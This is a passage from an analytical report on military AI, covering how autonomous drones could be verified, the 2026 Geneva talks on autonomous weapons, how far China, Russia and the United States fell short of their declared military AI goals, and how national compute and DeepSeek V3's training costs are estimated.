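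North Korea's claims are the hardest to check. In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with new AI technology, and published photographs of drones striking vehicles. The photographs make the claim only slightly more likely, because a pilot could have steered the drones, or a crew could have loaded the coordinates of parked vehicles before take-off. When Kim watched further tests that September, he ordered the rapid development of AI technology for the drones, which suggests that much of the work remained. Still, observers shouldn't dismiss the claim, since the chips are small commercial products and North Korean troops had recently seen drone warfare while fighting for Russia. By the test used for the minister's swarm, North Korea had not demonstrated the AI it announced.

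### What captured drones can reveal

Ukraine can examine Russian drones directly because they regularly land on its territory more or less intact. Outside observers of Libya and North Korea had no such access to the weapons there. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an examination of the V2U, a drone that Russian forces were using near the city of Sumy. It contained a Chinese minicomputer with a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and image recognition. The drone had only one satellite navigation receiver, so the examiners thought it probably found its way by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. They concluded that it could use AI to search for and select targets.

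That same month a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, described a version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, that had a thermal camera and the same type of Nvidia module. Other drones carry computers for more ordinary purposes. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the jet-powered Geran-5, which Russia began using around the start of 2026, had a cheap Raspberry Pi microcomputer in a tracking unit with mobile phone modems.

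Finding an Nvidia module is strong evidence that a drone processes images, but only weak evidence that it chooses its own targets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of self-targeting drones carry such a module, as do 80% of lock-on drones and 5% of purely piloted ones. Finding one then raises the odds that a drone is self-targeting rather than purely piloted by a factor of 19. It raises the odds that the drone is self-targeting rather than lock-on by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, the same likelihood ratio as for the minister's boast.

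The radio is a better clue, because a drone with no working radio link cannot have a remote pilot. If such drones regularly hit moving trucks, software must be finding the trucks, since coordinates loaded before take-off would be out of date. The V2U, however, had a mobile phone modem that could have carried video to an operator and commands back to the drone.

Recovered code would be even better evidence. Examiners could look for a program that recognises tanks and trucks, and for instructions that start an attack without an operator's approval. They could also run the program on pictures of their own vehicles to see how often it was right, and might even learn from a stored log what happened on the last flight. But a careful designer can encrypt the storage or set it to erase on landing. The drones that arrive intact are those that failed to explode, and their software may also have malfunctioned.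 Code from one drone doesn't show what the rest are running a month later. Ukraine also has a reason to publicise its most alarming findings, since Western chips in Russian weapons strengthen its case for tighter export controls.

Wrecks can therefore often reveal a drone's capabilities, but seldom what it did. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. The wrecks from Ukraine are consistent with this view but do not prove it.

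### The Geneva talks of 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. The report applies the term to a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without operator intervention, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The chair explained at that day's meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, that a system's capability matters, not its primary function or the purpose it was designed for.

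This wording helps inspectors because a state could not excuse a self-targeting drone by saying that its crews always used manual control. But it also makes the boundary hard to find. A lock-on drone with a recognition program may be one setting away from being "capable", and the report does not specify how much modification counts. Inspectors might also not know what to inspect in a network of sensors, computers and weapons. Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis for EJIL: Talk!, argues that a different combination may carry out each attack, so nobody can necessarily say in advance which pieces make up the autonomous weapon.

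The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, did not provide for international inspection and left every check to the state that owned the weapon. Under the draft, states should review the legality of new weapons, review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects or attacks targets, and test weapons in realistic simulations. They had to have internal procedures for investigating incidents, but sharing their review practices with other states was voluntary.

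The final report was weaker still. The July draft still required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) noted in August. Traceability matters most for verification because it means being able to work out afterwards how an attack came about, which was the purpose of Gubrud and Altmann's records. A week after the report's adoption, Brazil and Cuba complained that the group had deleted the references to traceability. The negotiators also failed to agree on how a state should check changes to its own systems, such as software updates. The United States said that the group had run out of time to settle when and how states should review modifications, and France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements.

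The transcript of that later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows that the main states were far from accepting outside checks. The entry for Türkiye comes from its 4 September statement.

| State | Position on new rules | Position on checking them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough | Each state decides how to keep weapons under human control |
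| United States | More work on how existing law applies | Voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| China, United Kingdom | A new mandate that all can accept | No proposal |
| India | More discussion, without impeding research | States compare how they apply the agreed elements |
| Türkiye | No binding treaty | No duty to share source code or training data |
| France | Open to negotiating an instrument | More expert work on testing and on reviews of modified weapons |
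| Brazil | A binding protocol | Regrets the loss of traceability and reliability |

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the proposal. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Verification could return to the agenda in those talks, but a single state could block it again.

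### Would a treaty bind only the honest?

Supporters of a treaty can point to others that work without inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to be open about destroying their stocks but don't provide for formal inspections. They also find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference to its success, and that fear of retaliation matters more. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war.

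Verification can also be useful without being perfect. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, whom Mittelsteadt quotes, thought it should detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator any benefit. Even a weaker system may discourage cheating if states cannot be sure they will escape discovery. A defector, a stolen laptop or a drone that fails to explode could expose a secret self-targeting program at any time.

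The opposing case starts with military value. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, but a drone that can keep seeking targets after jamming cuts its radio link is very valuable. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while a party to it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. Singapore, which says it would like binding rules eventually, told the other CCW parties in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant autonomous capabilities.

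Reciprocity is also weaker here than in the wars Morrow studied. It works when each side can see what the other has done, but a soldier under attack cannot tell a drone that chose its own target from one whose pilot locked on to a target before the link failed. Cheating could therefore go unpunished, and an honest state could suffer retaliation for a violation it did not commit. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and both sides soon abandoned the restraint they had shown over bombing cities.

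A state could comply with a ban on self-targeting weapons until the day war begins, then convert thousands of drones overnight with a software update, so the ban would fail Nitze's test. But if the honest side already has lock-on drones and has continued its research, it can convert them the same way, which limits how long the cheat keeps its advantage. The honest side would still be behind for a while, because the cheat may have secretly tested its recognition program against real vehicles in snow and smoke. A ban that allowed research would therefore be less dangerous for the honest side than one that also prohibited it, though it would make cheating easier to hide.

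The opponents are right that nobody can currently verify a general ban on the capability in small drones, but their argument is weaker against limits on use. The December 2025 draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined area. If a drone destroyed a block of flats far outside that area, investigators could establish much of the violation from the damage and the wreck, without proving whether a person or a program had chosen the target. Russia could fairly reply that the existing laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilian homes.

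## Declared military AI goals and what was fielded: China, Russia and the United States, 2017 to 2026

The governments that argued in Geneva about autonomous weapons had been promising their own armed forces AI for years. Since 2017 China, Russia and the United States have all pursued goals for military AI or robots, some of them with a date attached. A dated goal lets an outsider work out how late a state is:

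delay = date the system was fielded − date promised

A state's delay in meeting its own goals is separate from its capability lag behind another country. A state three years behind its own schedule may still be ahead of a rival that never published one. To calculate the delay, an assessor needs a goal precise enough to check and evidence of what ordinary units have received, both of which are hard to find.

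### China's dates

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to catch up with the leading AI powers by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the yearly output of the "core" AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. By official Chinese figures, output passed 400 billion yuan well before 2025, but the same government decides which companies count as core.

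The plan was mainly about the civilian economy. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that the plan also required AI research to flow both ways between civilian and military laboratories. But it did not say how many AI systems the armed forces should have by any date.

The military goals are vaguer still. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force, describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages: mechanisation (modern vehicles, ships and aircraft), informatisation (networks and data) and *intelligentization* (AI and related technologies). *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes a 2017 speech in which Xi Jinping told the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation and make progress on informatisation by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. In 2019 the government admitted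 in a defence white paper that mechanisation was unfinished. In November 2020 a defence ministry spokesman announced that the PLA had "basically" achieved it. That may be true, but outsiders cannot test a claim worded so vaguely.

The PLA's next deadline is its hundredth anniversary in 2027, by which it is supposed to have advanced all three stages together. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) describes the most ambitious long-term goal as matching or exceeding American military capabilities by the middle of the century. Other statements have no deadline. The Chinese military author Chai Shan wrote that the future of air warfare was "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized aerial combat", according to The Washington Times (2026). No event could prove this prediction wrong, so it is evidence of little beyond what the PLA wants.

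### What the PLA tries to buy

Procurement notices are more informative. When a PLA unit wants something from a company it hasn't worked with before, it often publishes a request for proposals that describes the product and invites bids. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger collection, and used a language model again to translate each document and extract the details. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later papers. An earlier CSET study had used only 343 contracts, from 2020.

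Some of the requests are specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, make and spot deepfakes, or predict unrest from news and social media. One unit wanted to test the strength of encryption methods that probably included MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA may hold old intercepted messages that it still wants to read.

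These procurement requests deserve more trust than a speech. Officers wrote them for Chinese companies that would have to deliver the product, and a false request would bring in real bids. But a request mainly shows what the buyer wants. A unit that asks for software to find submarines probably has no satisfactory software for that task. The request should therefore slightly lower an assessor's estimate of what the PLA can do today and raise the estimate for a year or two later.

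Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think that many were trials and that the PLA may have expected little from each one. With so many requests, even a low success rate could matter. If one request in 20 led to a tool that ordinary units now use, 9,000 requests would have produced 450 tools, compared with 18 if the rate was one in 500. The actual rate cannot be determined from CSET's data, because the requests do not show whether the winning company's product worked or was adopted.

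The sample also leaves out classified requests, which probably cover the most advanced work. The researchers did not count requests by technique or task because many were too vague to sort or fell under several headings, so the study does not show what share of Chinese military AI goes to targeting. The documents have since disappeared from the public internet. CSET omits references to individual requests because they are sensitive, so other researchers have to ask it for the sources.

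Contract awards are evidence one step closer to a product. Remler, citing CSET's contract data, reports that 70% of the organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024 were vendors outside the traditional defence industry that reported no state ownership. This is good evidence that the PLA is reaching new suppliers. But the figure is a share of winners, not of contract value, and one contract with a large state-owned company can be worth more than a hundred with small firms.

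### What Chinese experts complain about

Bresnick instead read 130 articles on military AI, published from 2020 to 2022 in journals where Chinese defence specialists write for each other. He focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of the other 11 listed no author affiliation.

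Many of these authors thought the PLA was behind the American armed forces in developing and fielding AI. Some of the obstacles they described affect every modern military, such as keeping networks secure, maintaining communications in a major war and building AI that commanders can trust. Bresnick thought others were especially relevant to China. They wrote that the PLA had difficulty collecting, managing and analysing military data, that it needed better high-end sensors, and that its technical standards and testing of new systems were not rigorous enough.

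Like the Russian researcher who described the Uran-9's failures, these authors admitted weaknesses to colleagues, but they had interests of their own. An engineer at a missile company who writes that China needs better sensors may hope to sell them. Censorship discourages such admissions, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick allowed for this by treating a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacked it. That is reasonable, but it may misread a routine call for more research as an admission of weakness. He also warns that many authors had no access to secret programmes. Nearly all the articles appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they reveal little about how the PLA has used language models since.

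The PLA also criticises its own officers. Since the mid-2010s its newspapers have complained of "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, reach a decision, deploy their troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues connect this to the many requests for decision-support software, which PLA leaders hope will make up for weak officers. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the think tank CSIS, takes its title from another Chinese complaint, about the complacency of an army that has not fought a major war since 1979. Its sources included sailors, pilots and soldiers from the United States, Japan, India, Taiwan and elsewhere who had met the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. They can judge how well a crew handles its ship, but they can seldom tell what software the ship is running.

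### Does the PLA overrate AI?

Some American experts think Chinese strategists expect too much from AI and overlook its weaknesses. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, tested this in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) by reading everything on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 discussed intelligentization. Forty of those dealt with military decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and 10 with building a picture of the battlefield.

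He found plenty of warnings, so the charge that Chinese theorists overlook the weaknesses of AI is mostly wrong. Several writers explained that machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, while reconnaissance produces unlabelled data, some of it falsified by the enemy. Others worried that drones might attack against their operators' wishes, or that software might escalate a crisis faster than politicians could stop it. One argued against using ChatGPT in war because it can only guess about military matters missing from its training data.

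Some writers in the same newspaper were nevertheless wildly optimistic. They expected AI to help commanders first, then write whole operational plans, and finally run a battle from planning to execution. One argument was that AI had already beaten 90% of candidates in the American bar exam and so had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. This is weak because a bar exam has known answers and no opponent working against the candidate. A better argument was that larger models sometimes gain abilities that smaller ones lack, so the PLA should plan for future AI as well as existing systems. The capabilities of 2026 models make that look more sensible than it did in 2023.

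Takagi concludes that the PLA knows about the problems and is betting on AI anyway. He compares the bet to the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win a war. The comparison is a useful warning, but bombers mattered enormously even though the theory was wrong. A military can overrate a technology and still gain a good deal from it. Newspaper articles are also a poor guide to how much the PLA is committing to AI, since a writer can predict a revolution without having to fund one.

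### From purchase to use

The latest annual Pentagon report on Chinese military power came out on 23 December 2025. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarises its theme as simultaneous disruption and progress. Xi has purged many senior officers, but the Pentagon believes the PLA is still moving towards its 2027 goal. On AI, the Pentagon report said that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models in 2024, and it listed military uses for such models, such as writing code for cyber operations and answering commanders' questions. But according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), its claim about the PLA itself was that close ties with civilian researchers gave the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate" recent advances, so the PLA may not have used them yet.

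The Pentagon is more precise about hardware. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) called the WZ-9, a large Chinese drone, "semi-operational" because observers had seen it flying intermittently from a base in the South China Sea. Repeated flights from an ordinary base suggest that a drone has been fielded, and there is no real equivalent for software. Chinese exercises are less reliable evidence. The Pentagon found that China used official accounts and fake Taiwanese ones to exaggerate the PLA's abilities during the exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024. Budgets help little, because China doesn't publish its military spending on research or procurement. The Pentagon estimated China's total defence spending in 2024 at $304 billion to $377 billion, against an announced $231 billion.

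Remler considers today's Chinese models good enough for the PLA to use selectively in intelligence analysis and planning, partly because of their scores on software engineering tests, but too immature for wider use. Weapons rarely carry enough computing hardware or power to run a large model, and a missile moves too fast to wait for an answer over a network. Jamming and damaged sensors add to these difficulties. Researchers at Beihang University, a major PLA partner, have filed patents that use DeepSeek's models to improve how drone swarms make decisions, but inventors can file a patent long before they have a system that flies.

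Remler thinks Washington pays too much attention to how far China trails the United States and should ask what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. A model that can run a damaging cyberattack is a danger even if a better American model exists. That is the right approach for deciding what to defend against, but the gap still matters for other questions, such as whether export controls are slowing China down.

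The most specific recent evidence comes from Congress. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several procurement notices in it:

- In October 2024 a PLA unit wanted models from Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer, for a military office network.
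- In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would support development with DeepSeek and with Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to run four Chinese model families on an internal network with no internet connection.
- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practice, where the model was to support "intelligent attack".

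The sequence is consistent with the PLA moving its use of AI from office work towards operations, but four notices are too few to establish a trend. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

In an annex, the committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include intercepting communications and cyber espionage. According to IANS, they had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

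The visits would be likely if Zhipu was helping the bureau build hacking tools, but also fairly likely if the bureau was looking to buy office software or checking a supplier's security. The annex is therefore much better evidence of contact than of capability. The chairmen were also arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. The report's classified annex may contain some.

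Some of the PLA's suppliers are also foreign. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that researchers in China have used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. An assessor who looked only at the quality of Chinese models would miss this.

### Russia's 30%

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia's defence ministry already had a programme for military robots that ran to 2025. Foreign analysts most often quote its target as making 30% of Russian military equipment robotic by 2025. In another version, remotely controlled and autonomous machines would supply 30% of combat power by 2030. The first target is a share of equipment and the second a share of combat power, so Russia could meet either one without meeting the other.

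Most of the robots that Russia displayed before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 were ground vehicles, and they played little part in the war. The Uran-6 cleared mines. The Uran-9, which had performed badly in Syria, was absent from the fighting. Early in 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, announced that four robots called Marker would go to the Donbas to attack Western tanks, but little evidence has emerged that they fought. In spring 2024 Russian troops sent small tracked robots with grenade launchers towards Ukrainian positions near Avdiivka, and Ukrainian drones destroyed them. Cheap ground robots became more common after that, mainly to carry supplies.

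Small flying drones had featured little in the publicity but became central to the war. Putin said Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. These are his own figures, but the number of attacks shows that the total was very large.

Whether Russia met its target depends almost entirely on what counts as equipment. An army with 20,000 armoured vehicles and guns, 200 of them robotic, has a robotic share of 1%. If it then buys a million small drones and counts each as a piece of equipment, the share rises to about 98%. Neither figure is useful, and measuring the share by cost or by damage done would make more sense. Ukrainian officials attribute most casualties at the front to drones, so by damage done Russia may well have passed 30%.

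But the target was for robots, and most of these drones have a human pilot. A better sign of progress in AI is the recognition hardware that Ukrainian examiners found in the V2U and in some Shaheds in 2025. Those drones came from wartime improvisation with imported chips, and a foreign analyst who had followed the official robot programme for ten years would probably not have predicted them.

### Replicator

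The United States set the clearest target of the three. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months, all cheap enough for commanders to risk losing them. Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers and hoped to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly.

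Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems to the armed forces by its August 2025 deadline, according to current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). Responsible Statecraft reports that the Congressional Research Service also put the number in the hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact figure is classified. Hicks had promised "multiple thousands." If that means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Replicator delivered less than half of what she promised.

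Officials had sounded confident throughout. The Belfer Center at Harvard noted that the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran Replicator, had reported being on track. In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth testified that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding" thousands of systems, a phrase that does not specify how many had been delivered. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), published that August, reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. Officials gave MeriTalk a similar account and called it major progress.

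These statements could all be true, because they refer variously to delivered, contracted and planned drones. They also make the length of the delay hard to estimate. If the programme had delivered 500 drones in 24 months, it would need another six years to reach 2,000 at the same pace, but only six months if the factories with contracts could ship 250 a month. A foreign intelligence service that counted American contracts in August 2025 would have overestimated the fielded force several times over, much as CIA analysts once overestimated Soviet missile numbers by counting what factories could build.

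Some drones had technical faults, and the services struggled to work out how to use others. The Pentagon moved the programme to a new organisation. Replicator's defenders say its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys drones, and The Washington Times reported their view that it succeeded. The defence is fair because Hicks had this aim from the start, but it is much harder to check than a count of drones.

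Project Maven, an older American project, met its deadline. It began in April 2017 to apply image recognition to drone video, and its managers promised to have software in a war zone by the end of the year. American forces in the Middle East were using it that December. But the early software made many mistakes, and Maven took several more years to become a widely used system for finding and managing targets.

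| Goal | Date due | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan a year | 2025 | Passed early, by official figures | None |
| China: PLA basically mechanised | 2020 | Ministry declared it achieved in November 2020 | None by its own account |
| China: PLA centenary goal, including progress on intelligentization | 2027 | Wide experimentation; little public evidence of fielded AI | Not yet due |
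| Russia: 30% of military equipment robotic | 2025 | Few ground robots; over a million small drones a year, most with pilots | None if every drone counts; at least a year if only vehicles do |
| United States: Maven image recognition in a war zone | End of 2017 | In use in December 2017 | None for first use; years for wide use |
| United States: Replicator, "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems | August 2025 | Hundreds | Length unknown; at least half missing at the deadline |

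### Why fielding takes so long

Commercial developers can train a language model on data from the internet, but nobody has a comparably large set of labelled sonar recordings of American submarines. The PLA also lacks recent combat data because it has fought no recent war. Exercises provide some data, but Chinese forces play the enemy and behave like Chinese forces.

Poor data also makes testing harder, because engineers need realistic cases to find out when a system fails. Without good tests, commanders have little reason to trust a system. This creates a problem for the PLA, whose leaders want AI partly because they distrust their officers' judgement but would need those same officers to recognise when the software was wrong.

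The military then has to connect the new system to the radios, maps and databases that units already use. Wang and colleagues consider this integration key to the PLA's plans, and Remler names old software and data systems as a significant constraint. Replicator needed drones from many companies to work with each other and with forces that had never trained with them.

Purchasing rules also cause delays. Many PLA requests were open only to companies at least three years old, which shut out some of the newest AI firms. The Pentagon says China's state-owned arms makers have little incentive to cut costs or become more efficient. In the United States, Hicks created Replicator because the usual purchasing process was too slow.

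### How war and commercial models shortened the wait

Some of these delays have shrunk since 2022. In Ukraine both armies get results from the front every day, and a drone maker can change its software and learn within a week whether the change helped. Russia began using Iranian Shahed drones in autumn 2022, was assembling them itself in 2023, and was fitting some with recognition hardware by mid-2025.

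Commercial models let an army start with a finished product. The PLA was asking for DeepSeek's models by the end of 2024, though the company was founded only in 2023. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give millions of its staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's. DefenseScoop reported that early users gave it mixed reviews.

How much time a free model saves depends on the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a targeting system needs 12 months to develop a model, 12 to connect it to sensors and weapons, and 12 to test it and train its users. A free model cuts the wait from 36 months to 24. A tool that summarises documents might need the same 12 months for the model but only three for everything else, so the wait falls from 15 months to three. This may be why the public evidence of the PLA using language models is strongest for offices,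 hospitals and intelligence analysis, and weakest for weapons.

The United States has gone further. Remler cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude models to help with targeting in Iran in 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The number of strikes doesn't show how many the forces could have carried out without Claude, or how many of the targets were correct. But the reports are evidence of wartime use, and nobody has yet produced such evidence for a Chinese language model in the PLA.

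Cyber operations may have the shortest delay, because they need no vehicle, radio or factory. Remler also recounts Anthropic's discovery that a probably Chinese group had used Claude to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. The group needed neither a Chinese model nor a PLA procurement programme, and counting tenders would not have revealed the campaign.

### Why a missed target does not prove weakness

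Replicator's shortfall is weak evidence about the balance between American and Chinese forces. Several hundred well-placed drones could matter more than several thousand in storage, and the United States had many other weapons, including AI systems outside Replicator. The programme looked like a failure because Hicks had set a target number and a deadline. China's leaders gave the PLA no comparable number, so a shortfall there could not be measured in the same way.

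Ambitious targets are also easier to miss. A state that promises 5,000 drones and delivers 900 has fallen far short, but it has delivered three times as many as a state that promised 300 and met its target. Rivals should therefore look at how many drones a state delivers rather than whether it met its target. Governments may set targets they expect to miss, to push their own bureaucracy or to win money from parliament.

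Sometimes a state misses a target because it has found something better. Russia's generals had planned for robotic armoured vehicles, but learned during the war in Ukraine that cheap flying drones were far more useful. An assessor who reported in 2025 only that Russia had failed to build its planned robotic force would have been correct, but would have badly understated the danger to Ukrainian soldiers.

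A state can also fall short in public but succeed in a classified programme. This possibility deserves some weight, but secrecy cannot explain every failure to find evidence, as American analysts learned in Iraq. If the PLA used AI widely, thousands of people would have to train on it and maintain it, and some of them would probably complain about it where foreigners could read it. A small cyber unit working with one company could hide its use of AI much more easily.

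## Counting chips, power and training runs, 2022 to 2026

The chips used to train an AI model are harder to hide than an army's use of the model. Leading developers train their models on thousands of specialised processors at once, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. *Compute* is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A *training run* is the computation that produces a model from data. Since 2022, outsiders have judged a country's AI potential mainly by its compute.

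### Why analysts began counting chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, on the assumption that a country with fewer of them would build weaker AI. US officials therefore needed to know how many China had, both to judge its potential and to find out whether the controls were working. Chips are fairly easy to count. A few companies design most of them and report their sales to shareholders, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which leaves customs records.

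The export rules changed which chips there were to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts that they covered chips above certain levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded with the A800 and H800, which had less network bandwidth than the restricted A100 and H100 but were about as fast at arithmetic. Washington restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but arguably better than the H100 for running a finished model because of its high memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025.

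### Two ways to measure a training run

A language model consists of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Analysts can estimate the size of a training run from these two quantities:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The model does about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula omits some smaller calculations, so its result is slightly low.

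The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If a developer publishes enough figures, an outsider can calculate the implied utilization and check whether it is physically possible.

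### DeepSeek's claim

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. The software developer Simon Willison noted that its test scores were comparable to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours that would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. Many people took this to mean that export controls had failed, or that DeepSeek was lying.

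V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its *active* parameters, for any one token. The training run therefore took about:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported chip time is about 10 billion seconds, so each chip must have averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so utilization was about 33%. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Utilization measured against that peak is about 17%, and both percentages are plausible.

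For comparison, the American company Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Willison. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and the same calculation also gives a utilization of about 33%. DeepSeek used about an eleventh of Meta's chip time because V3 has about an eleventh as many active parameters, not because its chips ran unusually fast. An analyst who mistakenly entered all 671 billion of V3's parameters would have calculated that DeepSeek's chips ran at six times their peak speed, and concluded that the claim was false.

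Outsiders can check the parameter counts because V3 is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, but they must rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the tokens and the hours. DeepSeek's claim that it used 2,048 H800s is at least plausible. That many chips would take about 57 days to accumulate the reported hours, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s.

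This kind of check is much better for exposing impossible claims than for confirming true ones. Even at 50% utilization, DeepSeek's run would have needed about 1.85 million GPU-hours, so a claim of 500,000 would not have been credible. But if DeepSeek had secretly used twice the hours it reported, utilization would have been about 17% in 16-bit terms, which is poor but possible.

### What $5.6 million left out

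DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million cost figure by multiplying its chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated plainly that this excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the idea that this was the full cost more to the public's reaction than to DeepSeek. The figure also left out salaries and the price of owning the chips. The 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis concluded that the published figure was probably only a small part of the actual cost, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*.

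DeepSeek's claimed cost was roughly believable for one successful training run, but badly misleading as the cost of becoming a company that could carry one out. A government that wants to know whether a poorer state could copy DeepSeek needs the larger figure, and no comparable check exists for it.

### Adding up a country's chips

National estimates have to combine chips of very different speeds. The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent*, a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an Nvidia H100. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought add 224,000 to its total.

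ChinaTalk's estimate, which covers chips sold up to about the end of 2025, has four parts:

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
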